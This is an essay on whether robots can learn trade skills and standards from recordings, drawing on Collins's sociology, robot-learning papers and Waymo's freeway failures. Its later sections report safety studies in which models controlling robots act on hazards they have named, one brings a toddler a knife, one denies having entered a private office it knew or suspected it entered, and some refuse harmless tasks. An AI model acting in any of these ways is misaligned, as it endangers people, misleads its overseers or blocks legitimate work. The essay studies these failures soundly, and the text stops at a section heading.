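Dreyfus was partly right. Robots do improve by experiencing the results of their own actions, and recordings of flawless work leave out much of what they need. But his claim that learners must also feel responsible for those results is less well supported. Recap strengthens successful responses and weakens unsuccessful ones, much as Dreyfus described, using only a label for each attempt and a prediction of the time remaining. It doesn't require the robot to feel responsible for a failed attempt. Dreyfus could reply that none of these tasks calls for real expertise, which is probably true of folding T-shirts.

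Every apprentice has to practise and spoil some walls herself, but once one robot has learned to build boxes, engineers can copy its network to any identical robot in minutes.

A policy that only copies its demonstrators is unlikely to do much better than they do, but practice can take it further. Jin and colleagues' robot fitted windows faster than the operator could by remote control, much as GEN-1 outpaced its demonstrators. Much of the gain came from removing the delays of remote control, so they do not claim that their robot is better than an installer working by hand.

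The further a robot improves in this way, the less its skill is the worker's. Jin and colleagues' training objective makes the trade-off explicit. In simplified form, the policy chooses a sequence of movements $u$ in situation $s$ to minimise

$$-Q(s,u) + \alpha\,\lVert u - u_{\text{copy}}\rVert^2$$

$Q(s,u)$ is the system's estimate of how likely the sequence is to lead to success, and $u_{\text{copy}}$ is what a network that imitates earlier behaviour would do. A large $\alpha$ keeps the robot close to that behaviour, while a small one lets it do whatever seems likely to work. Even the imitating network departs from the operator's behaviour, because half of its training data comes from the practice sessions and only half from the original demonstrations.

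A factory owner may not care whether a robot learned by copying or by practising. If it can do the installer's job unaided in her usual conditions, it has captured her skill, even if it has its own way of freeing a jammed window. But success after practice is weaker evidence about what the installer knew and whether a recording could convey it. In Jin and colleagues' tests, the 75 to 87 per cent that the robot achieved before practising is better evidence on both points than the 100 per cent it reached afterwards.

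Practice can also remove parts of a skill that nobody thought to score. Jin and colleagues count a window as fitted if its centre is within two millimetres of the target, it is almost still, and it faces roughly the right way. The last condition alone would allow a tilt of up to 18 degrees, so the tight opening has to keep the window straight. The score does not include scratches. An installer who takes care not to scrape the frame will pass on some of that care in her demonstrations, but a robot practising for this score gains nothing from it and may lose it if scraping is quicker.

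When a robot learns by practice, someone has to decide what counts as success. In Amin and colleagues' experiments, people judged each attempt on several aspects of quality. The scoring also penalised every extra step, which rewarded speed whether or not a customer would care about it. The robot learned to fold T-shirts reliably with the collar facing up after the researchers made that part of the test.

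## Knowing what counts as good work in a trade

Building sites often have no equivalent of the rule about collars, so workers have to know what work will be accepted. Collins expects machines to fail at this because it requires collective tacit knowledge.

What counts as good work in a trade depends on the circumstances. A tiler finds that a bathroom wall leans, so the last column of tiles will taper by eight millimetres. He hides the taper behind the door in a rented flat, but in a hotel he stops and asks for the wall to be straightened, although neither customer has ever mentioned tapers. An electrician's drawing puts a socket where a radiator now hangs. In a bedroom, she moves the socket along without asking, because her trade treats such positions as approximate. In a fitted kitchen, she phones first, because a cabinetmaker may have cut panels to match the drawing. On a site where nobody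 may cross the red tape until an inspector has visited, a foreman thanks a labourer for crossing it to turn off a leaking tap, but would have sent him home for crossing it to fetch his sandwiches.

None of this takes much dexterity, but even a highly dexterous newcomer could get every decision wrong. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, mentions that "legitimate rule-breaking", the kind of decision the labourer makes, exposed the limits of older computer programs, because human rule-following often involves breaking the rule.

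### The argument against copying

Collins's work suggests an argument against imitation learning, though he did not put it in these terms:

1. Some manual work consists of polimorphic actions, whose correct behaviour changes with the social situation.
2. Doing these actions properly takes social fluency.
3. Social fluency comes only from socialisation in the group.
4. Learning from recordings is not socialisation.
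5. Therefore, a machine that learns only from recordings cannot capture this work.

Social fluency is the ability to follow a group's unwritten rules as its members do, and socialisation means picking up those rules by mixing with the members. Collins compares a person to a thermometer in a liquid, because what a person knows depends on the groups around them. His diagram of society includes bricklayers, plumbers and car mechanics, each with their own specialist knowledge, inside a wider society that shares a language, a moral code and a sense of what is clean or dirty. An apprentice tiler therefore starts with much of the knowledge he needs. He already knows that hotels care about appearances, but he has to learn from other tilers how large a taper they would accept.

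The conclusion follows if the premises are true. It does not apply to planing an edge or clipping in a cable, or to machines that learn in other ways.

### Taking the judgement out of the job

Trades can make less of their work polimorphic. A contract can require a gap of two to four millimetres round every door, and a factory can supply the door and frame as a set, so that the gap always comes out right. The fitter then does the same thing each time, and a robot could copy it. Much new building already works this way.

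But somebody had to choose two and four millimetres, just as the bread machine's designers had to choose what sort of loaf was good enough. The rule is also no help when the building does not match the drawing. *Advancing Improvisation in Human-Robot Construction Collaboration* (Atibila, Kamat and Menassa, 2026), a review of 214 articles on construction robots, cites field research which found that every disruption on a site required an adaptive response. Often the foreman improvised a new plan and the crew carried it out.

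Many of these disruptions are physical rather than social. In one example from Atibila and colleagues, bricklaying robots use laser feedback to shift a brick by a few millimetres but cannot change the laying pattern when the mortar is poor. Better sensors and more practice might solve that problem, since whether a wall stands doesn't depend on what people think of it, but whether the new pattern is acceptable on the front of a house does.

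The first premise therefore seems true of repair and renovation, and less true of new buildings made from standard parts. The amount of polimorphic work can also fall, because a firm that wants to use robots has a reason to standardise whatever it can.

### Driving as a test

A machine might behave correctly in social situations without being socially fluent. The best evidence for this comes from driving. Collins thought that driving in traffic, like cycling in it, takes collective knowledge. Lowney cites a 2010 passage in which Collins argued that computers would never manage it.

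Alphabet's driverless taxi company, Waymo, now provides more than half a million rides a week. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026, in Fortune) reports the company's safety figures for more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Compared with human drivers in similar conditions, Waymo's cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes that caused injuries, 95 per cent fewer that caused serious injury or death, and 93 per cent fewer that injured pedestrians. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that it is hard to draw firm conclusions from earlier driving data because the cars and their software keep changing.

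The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, did its own study in four cities. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) puts the reduction at 76 per cent in Phoenix and 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small.

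A car could have a low crash rate and still fit in badly with other road users because it drives too timidly. But if Waymo's cars often braked unexpectedly, other drivers would probably run into the back of them. *Rise of the machines*, the research paper on the IIHS study, reports that they were hit from behind 40 per cent less often than human drivers were. Other people can apparently predict what these cars will do, which is a large part of what Collins thought a machine could not manage.

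The cars have done worse on freeways. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) describes what led to the ban. On 5 November, three cars drove into an active construction closure near Burlingame. The next day, in San Francisco, another tried to get round highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt. Waymo paused its freeway rides in other states too. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company then issued two recalls. Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that they covered all 4,488 of its driverless cars, because cars had entered closed lanes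 and had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

Collins could fairly say he would expect this sort of failure. Overtaking a slow vehicle is usually fine, but it is wrong when the vehicle is a patrol car holding everyone back, and the driver has to understand what the officers are doing to know that. In all these incidents, people had temporarily suspended the usual rules of the road, much as the foreman did for the leaking tap.

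However, the cars broke rules that are easy to tell a learner, such as not to enter a closed lane or overtake a police car that is holding back traffic. The cars may have lacked relational knowledge, or failed to recognise the cones and signals. If so, engineers should be able to supply what was missing. Similar incidents took place in May, and CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes an earlier recall, after cars had driven past signs closing the ramps. Waymo tried to fix the problem and gradually restored freeway rides from late July, but the department says its cars kept entering construction zones. One failed fix is weak evidence that the problem is hard in principle, but it suggests that the cars lacked more than a single fact.

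Even a successful fix might not be enough. Lowney discusses Collins's example of a computer that cannot tell when someone has misspelled a word on purpose. A programmer can add a few lines of code for the cases people have noticed, but people still needed collective knowledge to see that those misspellings were right. Similarly, a rule about patrol cars might not help when a farmer stands in the road to let his cows cross.

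Two further facts limit what driving can show about imitation. Reimer points out that remote staff can step in when a car has a problem, so some of the social judgement may be theirs. Measuring their share would require figures on how often they help and with what. Developers also combine imitation with detailed maps, practice in simulation and rules written by engineers. Waymo's record is therefore good evidence that a machine can handle ordinary traffic without a social life, which makes the second premise too strong, but it is not evidence that recordings of drivers would have been enough.

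### Fluency from text

Language seemed to be the clearest case of something machines could learn only by joining society. In an interview with Richards for BCS, the British professional body for computing, Collins proposed testing translation software with a sentence about a trophy that would not fit in a suitcase because "it" was too small. The right French pronoun depends on whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase, and Google Translate chose the wrong one. Collins thought that progress would require machines that could take part in social life, and that nobody knew how to build them.

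Language models now handle such sentences easily, after training mostly on text. In *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, a review of Collins's book on AI, Baum (2020) suspected that something like this might be possible. He recalled a survey he had helped run about ten years earlier, in which most of the experts thought an advanced AI would probably need no contact with the world beyond text or voice. Baum was inclined to agree, though he found the question hard to settle.

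By 2024, Collins had changed his view and concluded that language models come closer to socialisation than any earlier kind of AI. Older programs contained rules that somebody had extracted by observing or interviewing people, and those rules went out of date as society changed. A language model finds for itself the patterns that people have put into their writing, which he calls "implicit supervision".

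Collins still thinks language models get the wrong sort of socialisation. Children start in a small group of people who trust one another and describe the world consistently. They hear the same object called a cup every time, and Collins speculates that this is how they acquire the idea of truth. They go on to school, and later perhaps to an apprenticeship, where they learn a specialist language. A language model starts partway through this process, with written language, and takes in every group's opinions at once. People with eccentric views are often the most active on the internet, and nothing there identifies them as eccentric. Collins concludes that a better socialisation is a more restricted one.

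Developers make up for this afterwards by training models on human judgements of their answers, which Collins calls retrospective socialisation. He gives the example of workers in Kenya who labelled toxic text for OpenAI, and says this could work because many societies seem to share basic moral categories. Far fewer people share the standards of a trade. Somebody who can recognise a threat may not know whether a joint is good enough for a shop front, so developers would have to ask joiners.

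Collins's revision weakens the original argument. If reading text counts as socialisation, machines can be partly socialised by records of what people have said, and it is harder to maintain that learning from recordings never counts. If reading does not count, machines have become fluent in language without being socialised. In either case, "cannot" is too strong. Collins can still argue that fluency learned from text will be patchy and will fail where a group has not written down what it knows.

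### A car or a goat

Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, look for such gaps. They begin with a study in which Collins sent physicists a paper that attacked the standard way of detecting gravitational waves. One physicist called it professionally done, but none wanted to follow it up, because they had never heard of the author or the journal and thought the style was wrong and the line of argument out of date. Collins and Thorne argue that scientists acquire this judgement largely through conversation in small groups of experts, which language models have no access to.

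They then tried a puzzle that nobody had written about. In the original, known as the Monty Hall problem, a game show has a car in one of three boxes and a goat in each of the others. A contestant chooses box A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to reveal a goat and offers the contestant the chance to switch to B. The contestant should switch, because

$$P(\text{car in A}) = \tfrac{1}{3}, \qquad P(\text{car in B}) = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

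In Collins and Thorne's version, the players are the few survivors of an apocalypse. The probabilities are the same, but a goat gives milk and meat, while a car soon runs out of petrol. A contestant who wants a goat should stay with box A, which has a two-thirds chance of holding one.

In April 2025, Collins and Thorne put this question to 20 language models. All 20 recommended switching, and none mentioned that the contestant might prefer the goat. Fourteen people also replied. Collins and Thorne set aside four of their replies, two because they gave no reasons and two because they disputed the original solution. The other ten all mentioned that a goat might now be worth more than a car, including two that wrongly said the odds were even.

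Chance cannot explain this difference. Even if all four rejected replies counted as failures, ten of the 14 people would have succeeded, compared with none of the 20 models. But the comparison was not quite fair, because the researchers had first explained the original puzzle and its solution to the people, which may have prompted them to look for what had changed. The models came from only ten companies and had probably learned from much of the same text, so they were not really 20 separate tests. They are also far behind today's models.

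Collins and Thorne expected newer models to get the puzzle right within a year or so of publication. They would attribute this to people discussing the answer online, or developers adding it by hand, rather than to better reasoning. They cite an earlier variation with glass doors, through which the contestant could see the car. ChatGPT failed this in 2023 but later succeeded. Collins then invented a version in which the doors were solid but the goats had left droppings on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT handled it perfectly.

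Their explanation doesn't fit this last result well, because probably no one had discussed the droppings. They admit that how ChatGPT did it "remains a puzzle". The theory is also hard to disprove if any success might be due to something people had written. A better test would use new puzzles for each generation of models and keep them secret until every model had answered. If scores still rose, the improvement would have to be in the models.

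Collins and Thorne describe a failure that is still worth worrying about in a trade, in which a standard answer is so common in the written record that a model overlooks the detail that matters. When someone asked GPT-4o for the chance that a cat would be alive after a day in a box with a radioactive isotope, it answered 50 per cent, although the question said that the cat was dead when it went in. Nearly all written advice on hanging doors is to hang them straight. A robot built on a model with this weakness might hang a door straight even in a cottage where every other line is crooked.

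### Recording an apprenticeship

A tiler who wore a camera for a year would record the foreman saying "that'll do", a customer running a finger along the grout, and a colleague taking down a row and starting again. Apprentices learn the trade's standards partly from such moments, so the fourth premise is less obvious for this recording than for a two-minute clip of somebody folding a shirt. Turner holds that there are only social interactions and no collective knowledge beyond them. If so, a full enough record of these encounters would leave nothing out.

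Collins's own career supports this objection. He spent 45 years among gravitational wave physicists without becoming one, and twice passed convincingly as one in tests where he answered questions. Collins thinks enough immersion in a group's language can make someone indistinguishable from a full member, at least in conversation. If he could learn this much from talk, a machine might learn much of it from recordings of talk.

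One reply is that a learner needs to know whose words to trust. "That'll do" is better evidence of good work from a foreman who has checked the wall than from a workmate who wants to go home. Collins and Thorne can imagine placing a language model in a community of experts, where it would pick up understanding from their conversation, as Collins did among physicists. They think it would need structured exposure, as people get when they learn a wider field before joining a specialist group. Collins never had general training in physics, and they think he lacks some of the physicists' judgement as a result.

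Another reply is that apprentices find out what people think of their *own* work, while a recording shows only how the foreman reacted to someone else's. Robots can get this kind of feedback too, as when the window installer took over from the robot about to jam a window. A robot that worked with one crew for a year, heard their conversation and had its mistakes corrected would learn in something like the way an apprentice does.

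Collins would not object to such a robot. He told Richards that artificial intelligence is "about building a society", and he complains that engineers have neglected this. So the fourth premise is a fair criticism of most of today's robot datasets, which contain short clips of single tasks, but it is no reason to think that machines could never learn a trade's standards.

### What a trade never writes down

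Robots built on language models may not have to learn what counts as good work from scratch, because the models' training text includes building standards, manuals, forum arguments between plumbers and thousands of angry reviews. A model has probably learned from this text that hotels are more demanding than landlords. Decisions about how to do a job well also seldom need to be quick, so a slow general-purpose model could plan how to cut a door while a faster policy controlled the cutting.

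Some of what tradespeople know is unlikely to be in written text. Manuals and complaints cover the best and worst work, but few people write about the ordinary tiling that a customer looks at once and pays for. People also have good reason not to write down which rules they break. The foreman who thanked the labourer for stepping over the tape would hardly record it in the site diary. Other knowledge is too local, such as which architect doesn't mind if a socket moves. And if Collins and Thorne are right that new practices spread by word of mouth before anyone writes about them, text will always be somewhat behind the trade.

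Another problem with forums follows from what Collins says about the internet, which is that the joiners who post most are not necessarily the ones other joiners respect. A model trained on their posts might reproduce the standards of people who like debating joinery rather than those of respected joiners.

A model could also encode the right standard without it affecting the robot's movements. Its answer to a question about the cottage might be that the door should follow the crooked frame, but the policy that controls the saw might still cut the door square because every demonstrator did. To find out whether a robot has learned a trade's norms, researchers would therefore have to watch it work as well as question it.

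Construction robots offer some indirect evidence. Atibila and colleagues say that robots which learn from demonstrations can improvise only by interpolating between examples. They can handle wall panels of different sizes, or steel bars of different thicknesses, if the job is otherwise the same. Other systems compare a digital model of the building with the actual building and propose a correction when the two differ. The electrician did part of this when she found a radiator in the way of her socket. But a person still checks the proposed correction and decides whether to accept it, which is the part that takes knowledge of the trade.

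The review puts the ability to improvise at 25 per cent for robots that learn from demonstrations and about 50 per cent for an experienced worker. Robots that can consult a shared online store of knowledge rank above the worker. These figures appear to be the authors' own ratings of each category rather than test scores, so they don't show whether a robot's decisions would satisfy a site foreman.

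The experiments in which robots folded shirts, clipped in cables and fitted windows do not test a robot against a trade's own unwritten standards either, because researchers set the standard before the robot began. Nor do tests of whether a robot obeys written safety rules, since the labourer was right to break one.

### A test with crooked door frames

A direct test could use the joiner's problem. Researchers would measure a few hundred real doorways with crooked frames and write two descriptions of each. Some pairs would differ in a way that should matter to a joiner, such as whether the building is a family's cottage or a solicitor's office, and the rest only in a detail that shouldn't, such as the owner's name. A panel of experienced joiners would decide independently, for every description, whether to cut the door square or to follow the frame. The researchers would keep the cases secret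 and leave buildings of these types out of the robot's training.

The robot would then make the same decisions. A simple score is

$$D = h - f$$

where $h$ is the share of pairs in which the robot changes its decision in the same way as the panel, out of those where the panel changes its own. $f$ is the share in which the robot changes its decision although the panel does not. A robot that always cuts doors square scores zero, because both shares are zero. A robot that tosses a coin for every description scores about −0.25. It changes its decision in half of all pairs, so $f$ is about 0.5, but only half of those changes go the panel's way, so $h$ is about 0.25. Only a robot that responds to the right circumstances can score well.

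Joiners disagree with one another, so nobody would score a perfect 1. The fair comparison is with the scores of joiners who were not on the panel. Chance alone could move the score by up to about 0.2 in either direction with 50 pairs of each kind, or about 0.1 with 200 of each.

People from outside the trade should take the test too. If they did as well as the joiners, the decisions would require only ordinary social knowledge, and we would learn little about the trade from a robot's success. Testing joiners from another country would help show how local the standards are.

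The researchers could also have the decisions carried out and ask other joiners to guess which doors a colleague had planned. The same robot should cut all the doors, so that the quality of the sawing does not reveal which ones those were. If the joiners could not tell the difference, they would be right about half the time, and in most sets of 200 guesses they would score between 43 and 57 per cent.

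The researchers would test several versions of a robot to find out where its knowledge came from. The first would learn only from recordings of joiners' movements. The second would add a language model, the third would add a year of recorded conversation from building sites, and the fourth would also have worked with a crew that corrected it. By Collins's argument, the first version should score about zero or less, however many doors it has seen. He would be wrong about what copying can do if that version matched the joiners. If only the fourth matched them, he would be right that these standards come from socialisation, and engineers would have found a way to socialise a robot.

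## How to specify what an embodied agent should do

Even a robot that matched the joiners' decisions about crooked frames would need somebody to tell it which doors to hang and for whom. Robots that have not learned a trade's standards need people to supply those too. A robot's specification is everything that conveys what behaviour people want from it, including recordings, instructions, pictures, scores and rules. In imitation learning, recordings usually make up most of the specification, but they leave much of the desired behaviour unspecified.

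### A hundred similar boards

A joiner sands 100 similar oak boards and makes two passes over each. She may be following a rule of two passes per board, sanding until each board is smooth, or sanding until this customer would accept it. All three intentions lead to two passes on these boards, so recordings of her work look the same whichever one she has.

Recording more boards would not help. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an intention $h$ after seeing the recordings $D$ is

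$$P(h \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(D \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

All three intentions would produce two passes on every board, so $P(D \mid h)$ is 1 for each. If they are the only possibilities, the formula reduces to $P(h)$, the probability before anyone watched. Someone who starts out thinking "until smooth" is the most likely intention should be exactly as confident after 10,000 boards.

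A joiner's work on one unusual board would show what she is trying to achieve. Suppose the board needs four passes to become smooth, but it will form the back of a cupboard, where the customer would accept it after one. She will make two passes if she is following a two-pass rule, four if she wants the board smooth, and one if she is working to the customer's standard. Sun and colleagues found that robots learn movements more easily from consistent demonstrations, but if the materials are just as consistent, we can't tell from the recordings what the movements are for.

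Behaviour cloning provides no way to choose between these intentions. What the policy does with the rough board depends on which image features its network happened to link to stopping, and engineers may find out what it will do only by watching it.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell analysed a general version of this problem in 2000. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes someone's behaviour and tries to infer the reward function behind it, which gives the value of each situation to that person. A reward function $R$ explains the demonstrator's policy $\pi^*$ if no other policy $\pi$ would earn more on average:

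$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\!\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t)\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t)\right] \quad \text{for every } \pi$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, and $\gamma$, which lies between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward of zero in every situation satisfies this test, because every policy then earns the same. On the joiner's boards, a point for each of the first two passes also satisfies it, as does a reward for smoothness with a small penalty for each pass. Ng and Russell narrowed the choice by preferring simple rewards under which the demonstrator's choices earn clearly more than the alternatives. This preference is reasonable, but it comes from the engineer, not the recordings.

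Human error makes the inference harder still. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that a program cannot separate what people want from how well they pursue it by behaviour alone, even if it prefers simple explanations. A joiner who wants smooth boards and is good at sanding behaves just like one who wants rough boards and always gets it wrong. We reject the second explanation only because we already know a lot about joiners.

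### The lamp and the brake light

A policy can also fit its recordings by relying on the wrong cue. Suppose the joiner always pulls a lamp down to inspect a board after the last sanding pass. The policy could learn to put the sander away whenever the lamp is low. When the robot works alone, nobody lowers the lamp, so the robot may never stop sanding.

Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine named this problem causal confusion in 2019. Their example is a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy whose input includes the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts the recordings very well but is useless on the road, because the light comes on only after someone has braked. A policy without the light in its input has to learn from the traffic, so extra information can make a learner worse. To address this, they trained a policy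 that could act on different assumptions about which cues matter, then tested those assumptions by letting it act or by asking an expert.

Robot policies can make a similar mistake by ignoring their instructions. In Physical Intelligence's recordings, people cleared tables by putting rubbish in a bin and dishes in a tub. Ai and colleagues asked their robots to do the reverse. Their older models struggled, apparently because a dirty table had always been enough to predict what came next, so they had learned to ignore the words. The newer π0.7 did much better. In another test, it had to move food from the microwave to the fridge after seeing food moved only the other way, and it needed pictures of how each step should end as well as the instructions.

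Demonstrations of safe work also fail to teach a robot when not to do that work. *HazardArena* (2026) trained π0 on safe tasks only, then gave a real robot arm closely matched but dangerous instructions in five settings with hazards such as a baby, an electrical outlet and cleaning products. The robot completed 46 per cent of its attempts at the safe tasks and 39.6 per cent at the dangerous ones. It had learned how to hand things over, but its recordings didn't show which objects were unsuitable.

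Adding examples of refusal to the training cut dangerous completions from 198 in 500 attempts to two, and the robot did the safe tasks about as well as before. So the missing limit was easy to teach once somebody had thought of it. But five hazards are a small sample, and the robot might not refuse tasks that involve other hazards.

### Six ways to tell a robot what to do

Engineers can add other channels to the demonstrations, and each has its own weakness.

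| Channel | Conveys well | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Movement, timing and coordination | Leaves purposes and limits open |
| Language | Purposes, exceptions and things to avoid | Leaves out details of movement; the policy may ignore it |
| Goal image | How things should look and where they should go | Omits what a camera cannot see; includes details that don't matter |
| Quality rating | Which recordings are worth imitating | Applies the raters' standard to every job |
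| Live correction | Where the robot's own behaviour becomes unacceptable | Covers only mistakes that somebody notices |
| Written rule | Limits that apply to many jobs | Takes judgement to apply |

Physical Intelligence combines the first four in π0.7. A typical prompt for peeling vegetables includes the task, the current step ("pick up the peeler"), a length of 8,000 time steps (160 seconds on most of the company's robots), a quality score of 5, and a label for no mistakes. As in Recap, the labels describe recordings during training and serve as requests when the robot is working. The company always requests the top score and no mistakes, and sets the length so that only about 15 per cent of the recordings of that task are shorter.

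To test the labels, Ai and colleagues sorted their recordings of T-shirt and shorts folding by quality and speed, and trained models on the best 30, 50 and 80 per cent, and on all of them. Adding the worse recordings kept improving the models trained with labels, but could make those trained without labels worse.

A rater can use a score to convey a standard they could not describe, such as what makes a fold neat. But the score doesn't specify what the fold is for. A shirt folded for a shop window and one folded for a suitcase might both deserve a 5, so a robot asked for a 5 can't tell from the score which kind to produce. Asking for a 3 won't reliably produce a quick, plain fold either, because the folds that scored 3 in the recordings may have just been clumsy.

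Goal images supply details that instructions leave out. "Open the fridge door" does not specify how the gripper should hold the handle, so a separate model draws what the robot's cameras ought to see shortly afterwards. It draws new pictures when the step changes or after four seconds. The pictures also helped π0.7 follow unusual requests, such as one to pick up the object the speaker would use to eat soup. They would be less helpful for sanding, since a smooth board can look the same as one that still feels rough. A picture also shows the board in a particular place on the bench, and the robot cannot tell from the picture whether that place matters.

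A person can teach a robot an entire job with language if the robot can already make the movements. Ai and colleagues asked π0.7 to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, which they had never recorded a robot doing. After a few false starts, it did part of the job. It did much better when a person told it to grasp the handle with its left hand, open the fryer, pick up the sweet potato with its right hand, put it in and close the fryer.

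After the robot had made several coached attempts, the researchers trained another policy to produce the next instruction from the task, the robot's observations and the instructions so far. On five unfamiliar tasks, the robot then worked alone about as well as it had with a coach, though nobody had recorded any new movements by remote control. Ai and colleagues searched the training data for air fryers and found only two of their own recordings, both of a robot closing one, and some from an outside dataset.

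The coach supplied relational knowledge, mainly the order of the steps and which hand to use, and π0.7 already had enough bodily skill to carry out the steps. Coaching would be less useful for teaching a robot how hard to press a sander. Ai and colleagues put π0.7's success rate on unfamiliar tasks at 60 to 80 per cent, while the rate on familiar tasks is often above 90 per cent.

Live correction shows a robot what to do after its own mistakes, as the window installer's correction did when the robot was about to jam a window. But a correction can be ambiguous too. If the joiner lifts the sander away from the edge of a board, she may mean that the robot should press less, move faster or keep off edges altogether.

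People can also believe that a robot has learned from a correction when it has not. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 papers on people teaching robots. In some of the studies, the robot learned nothing from the teaching, but its gaze and responsiveness made it seem to learn, and people exaggerated their actions and adjusted their timing to help it. A joiner who has corrected a robot should therefore watch it sand another board before she leaves it to work alone.

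### When improvising is a fault

A more capable robot needs a specification that rules out more behaviour. A machine that replays a painter's movements will not start tidying the workshop. Generalist reports that GEN-1 shakes a bag to settle its contents, reorganises misplaced items and reaches for falling objects without being trained to. The company regards such behaviour as a strength that can sometimes be a liability, because physical actions have real consequences.

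Whether a robot's action is a fault depends on the job. Shaking a bag to settle its contents works for T-shirts but could break light bulbs. Returning a chisel to its rack is helpful unless the joiner left it out on purpose. A success rate would probably count all of these actions as recoveries, so training for success alone could make them more common.

Generalist concludes that success is "task-specific, workflow-specific, and ultimately user-defined," and that what a robot should not do may matter more than what it must do. Users have to supply much of this, because nobody else knows about the light bulbs. But other people also have a say, so some limits have to apply whoever gives the instructions. For example, a customer in a hurry cannot authorise a robot to swing a plank past an apprentice's head.

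### Robot constitutions and the ASIMOV tests

Written rules could set such limits, but a robot would have to interpret them. The best-known rules for robots come from Isaac Asimov's fiction, in which the first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Because fine wood dust damages the lungs, a robot could take this law to mean that it must stop the joiner from sanding by hand, or only that it should switch on the dust extractor. As Ryle found with the chess maxims, a further rule about how to apply this one would also need interpreting.

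In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tried to make rules for robots more useful by deriving them from data. They created the first ASIMOV benchmark from real scenes and hospital injury reports, and used text and image generators to add more situations. The benchmark contains 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions. The researchers give a model a situation and an instruction, ask whether the instruction is desirable, and compare its answer with people's.

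They also developed a way to generate robot constitutions, lists of written principles that a model consults when judging an action. An automatic process then amends the principles to make them more nuanced. With the best generated constitution, a model agreed with people 84.3 per cent of the time, more often than with no constitution or one written by people. About one judgement in six still differed from people's. That would be far too many for a robot that makes hundreds of decisions a day with no other safeguards, though many of those decisions would be easier than the ones in the test.

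Later versions test a wider range of skills. ASIMOV-2.0, described in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, covers common-sense risks such as lifting a box that may be too heavy or handing a child hot coffee. It also uses realistic videos of safe situations turning dangerous to test whether a model recognises when to intervene. ASIMOV-Agentic, which Parada (2026) announced in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, tests whether a model refuses unsafe commands, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when it is uncertain. The newest version, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, tests resistance to attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports a score of 99.5 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

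These scores measure different things, so the rise from 84.3 to 99.5 per cent does not show that robots' judgement has improved by that much. A model could resist nearly every trick and still misunderstand an honest request. The tests are also mainly about danger, so a robot could pass all of them and still hang every door crooked. Of the abilities they cover, asking for help when uncertain comes closest to what a trade requires, as when a tiler phones the customer about a leaning wall.

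### Judging well and acting badly

A model that gives the right answer about a situation may still do the wrong thing in it. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models that work with images and text on eleven laboratory and household tasks in which the instruction seems harmless but the scene contains a hazard. Each task appeared in six settings, ranging from chat questions about an imaginary robot to control of a simulated robot arm. The models took hazardous actions in 14 per cent of chat episodes and 47 per cent of simulator episodes. For the worst-affected model, the rate rose from 2 to 80 per cent. Open-weight models accounted for most of the overall increase.

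In 73 per cent of the unsafe episodes, the model had mentioned the hazard before it acted, so it had the relevant knowledge but did not act on it. In the same way, a robot's answer about a cottage door can differ from the cut it makes. The models also gave way to an operator's objections about twice as often when controlling a robot as in chat. The safest models were sometimes too cautious about tasks with no hazard.

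Perception causes other failures. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models nearly always behaved well when they read about the situations, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Poor perception does not explain every failure. In 62 of 100 simulations, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the scenarios to expose failures, so these rates do not predict how often a robot would behave this way in a home.

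Refusals seem inconsistent on real robots too. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports on RoboHarm, a test in which three models controlling real robot arms received five deliberately dangerous instructions. The models refused in 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. If the trials were spread evenly across models and tasks, that model refused that task every time, and the other combinations produced two refusals in 280 trials. This looks more like a reaction to one particular request than a general understanding of harm.

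A written rule can therefore fail because the robot does not perceive that it applies, or because the robot perceives this and acts anyway. More rules would fix neither problem. A limit on the motor's force works in both cases, whatever the model concludes about the scene. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes separate layers of safeguards that deal with meaning, physical safety and how people operate the robot, and compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, each with its own holes. Physical limits are also blunt. A force limit low enough to protect a hand may be too low to push a tight joint together.

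### Every agreement has gaps

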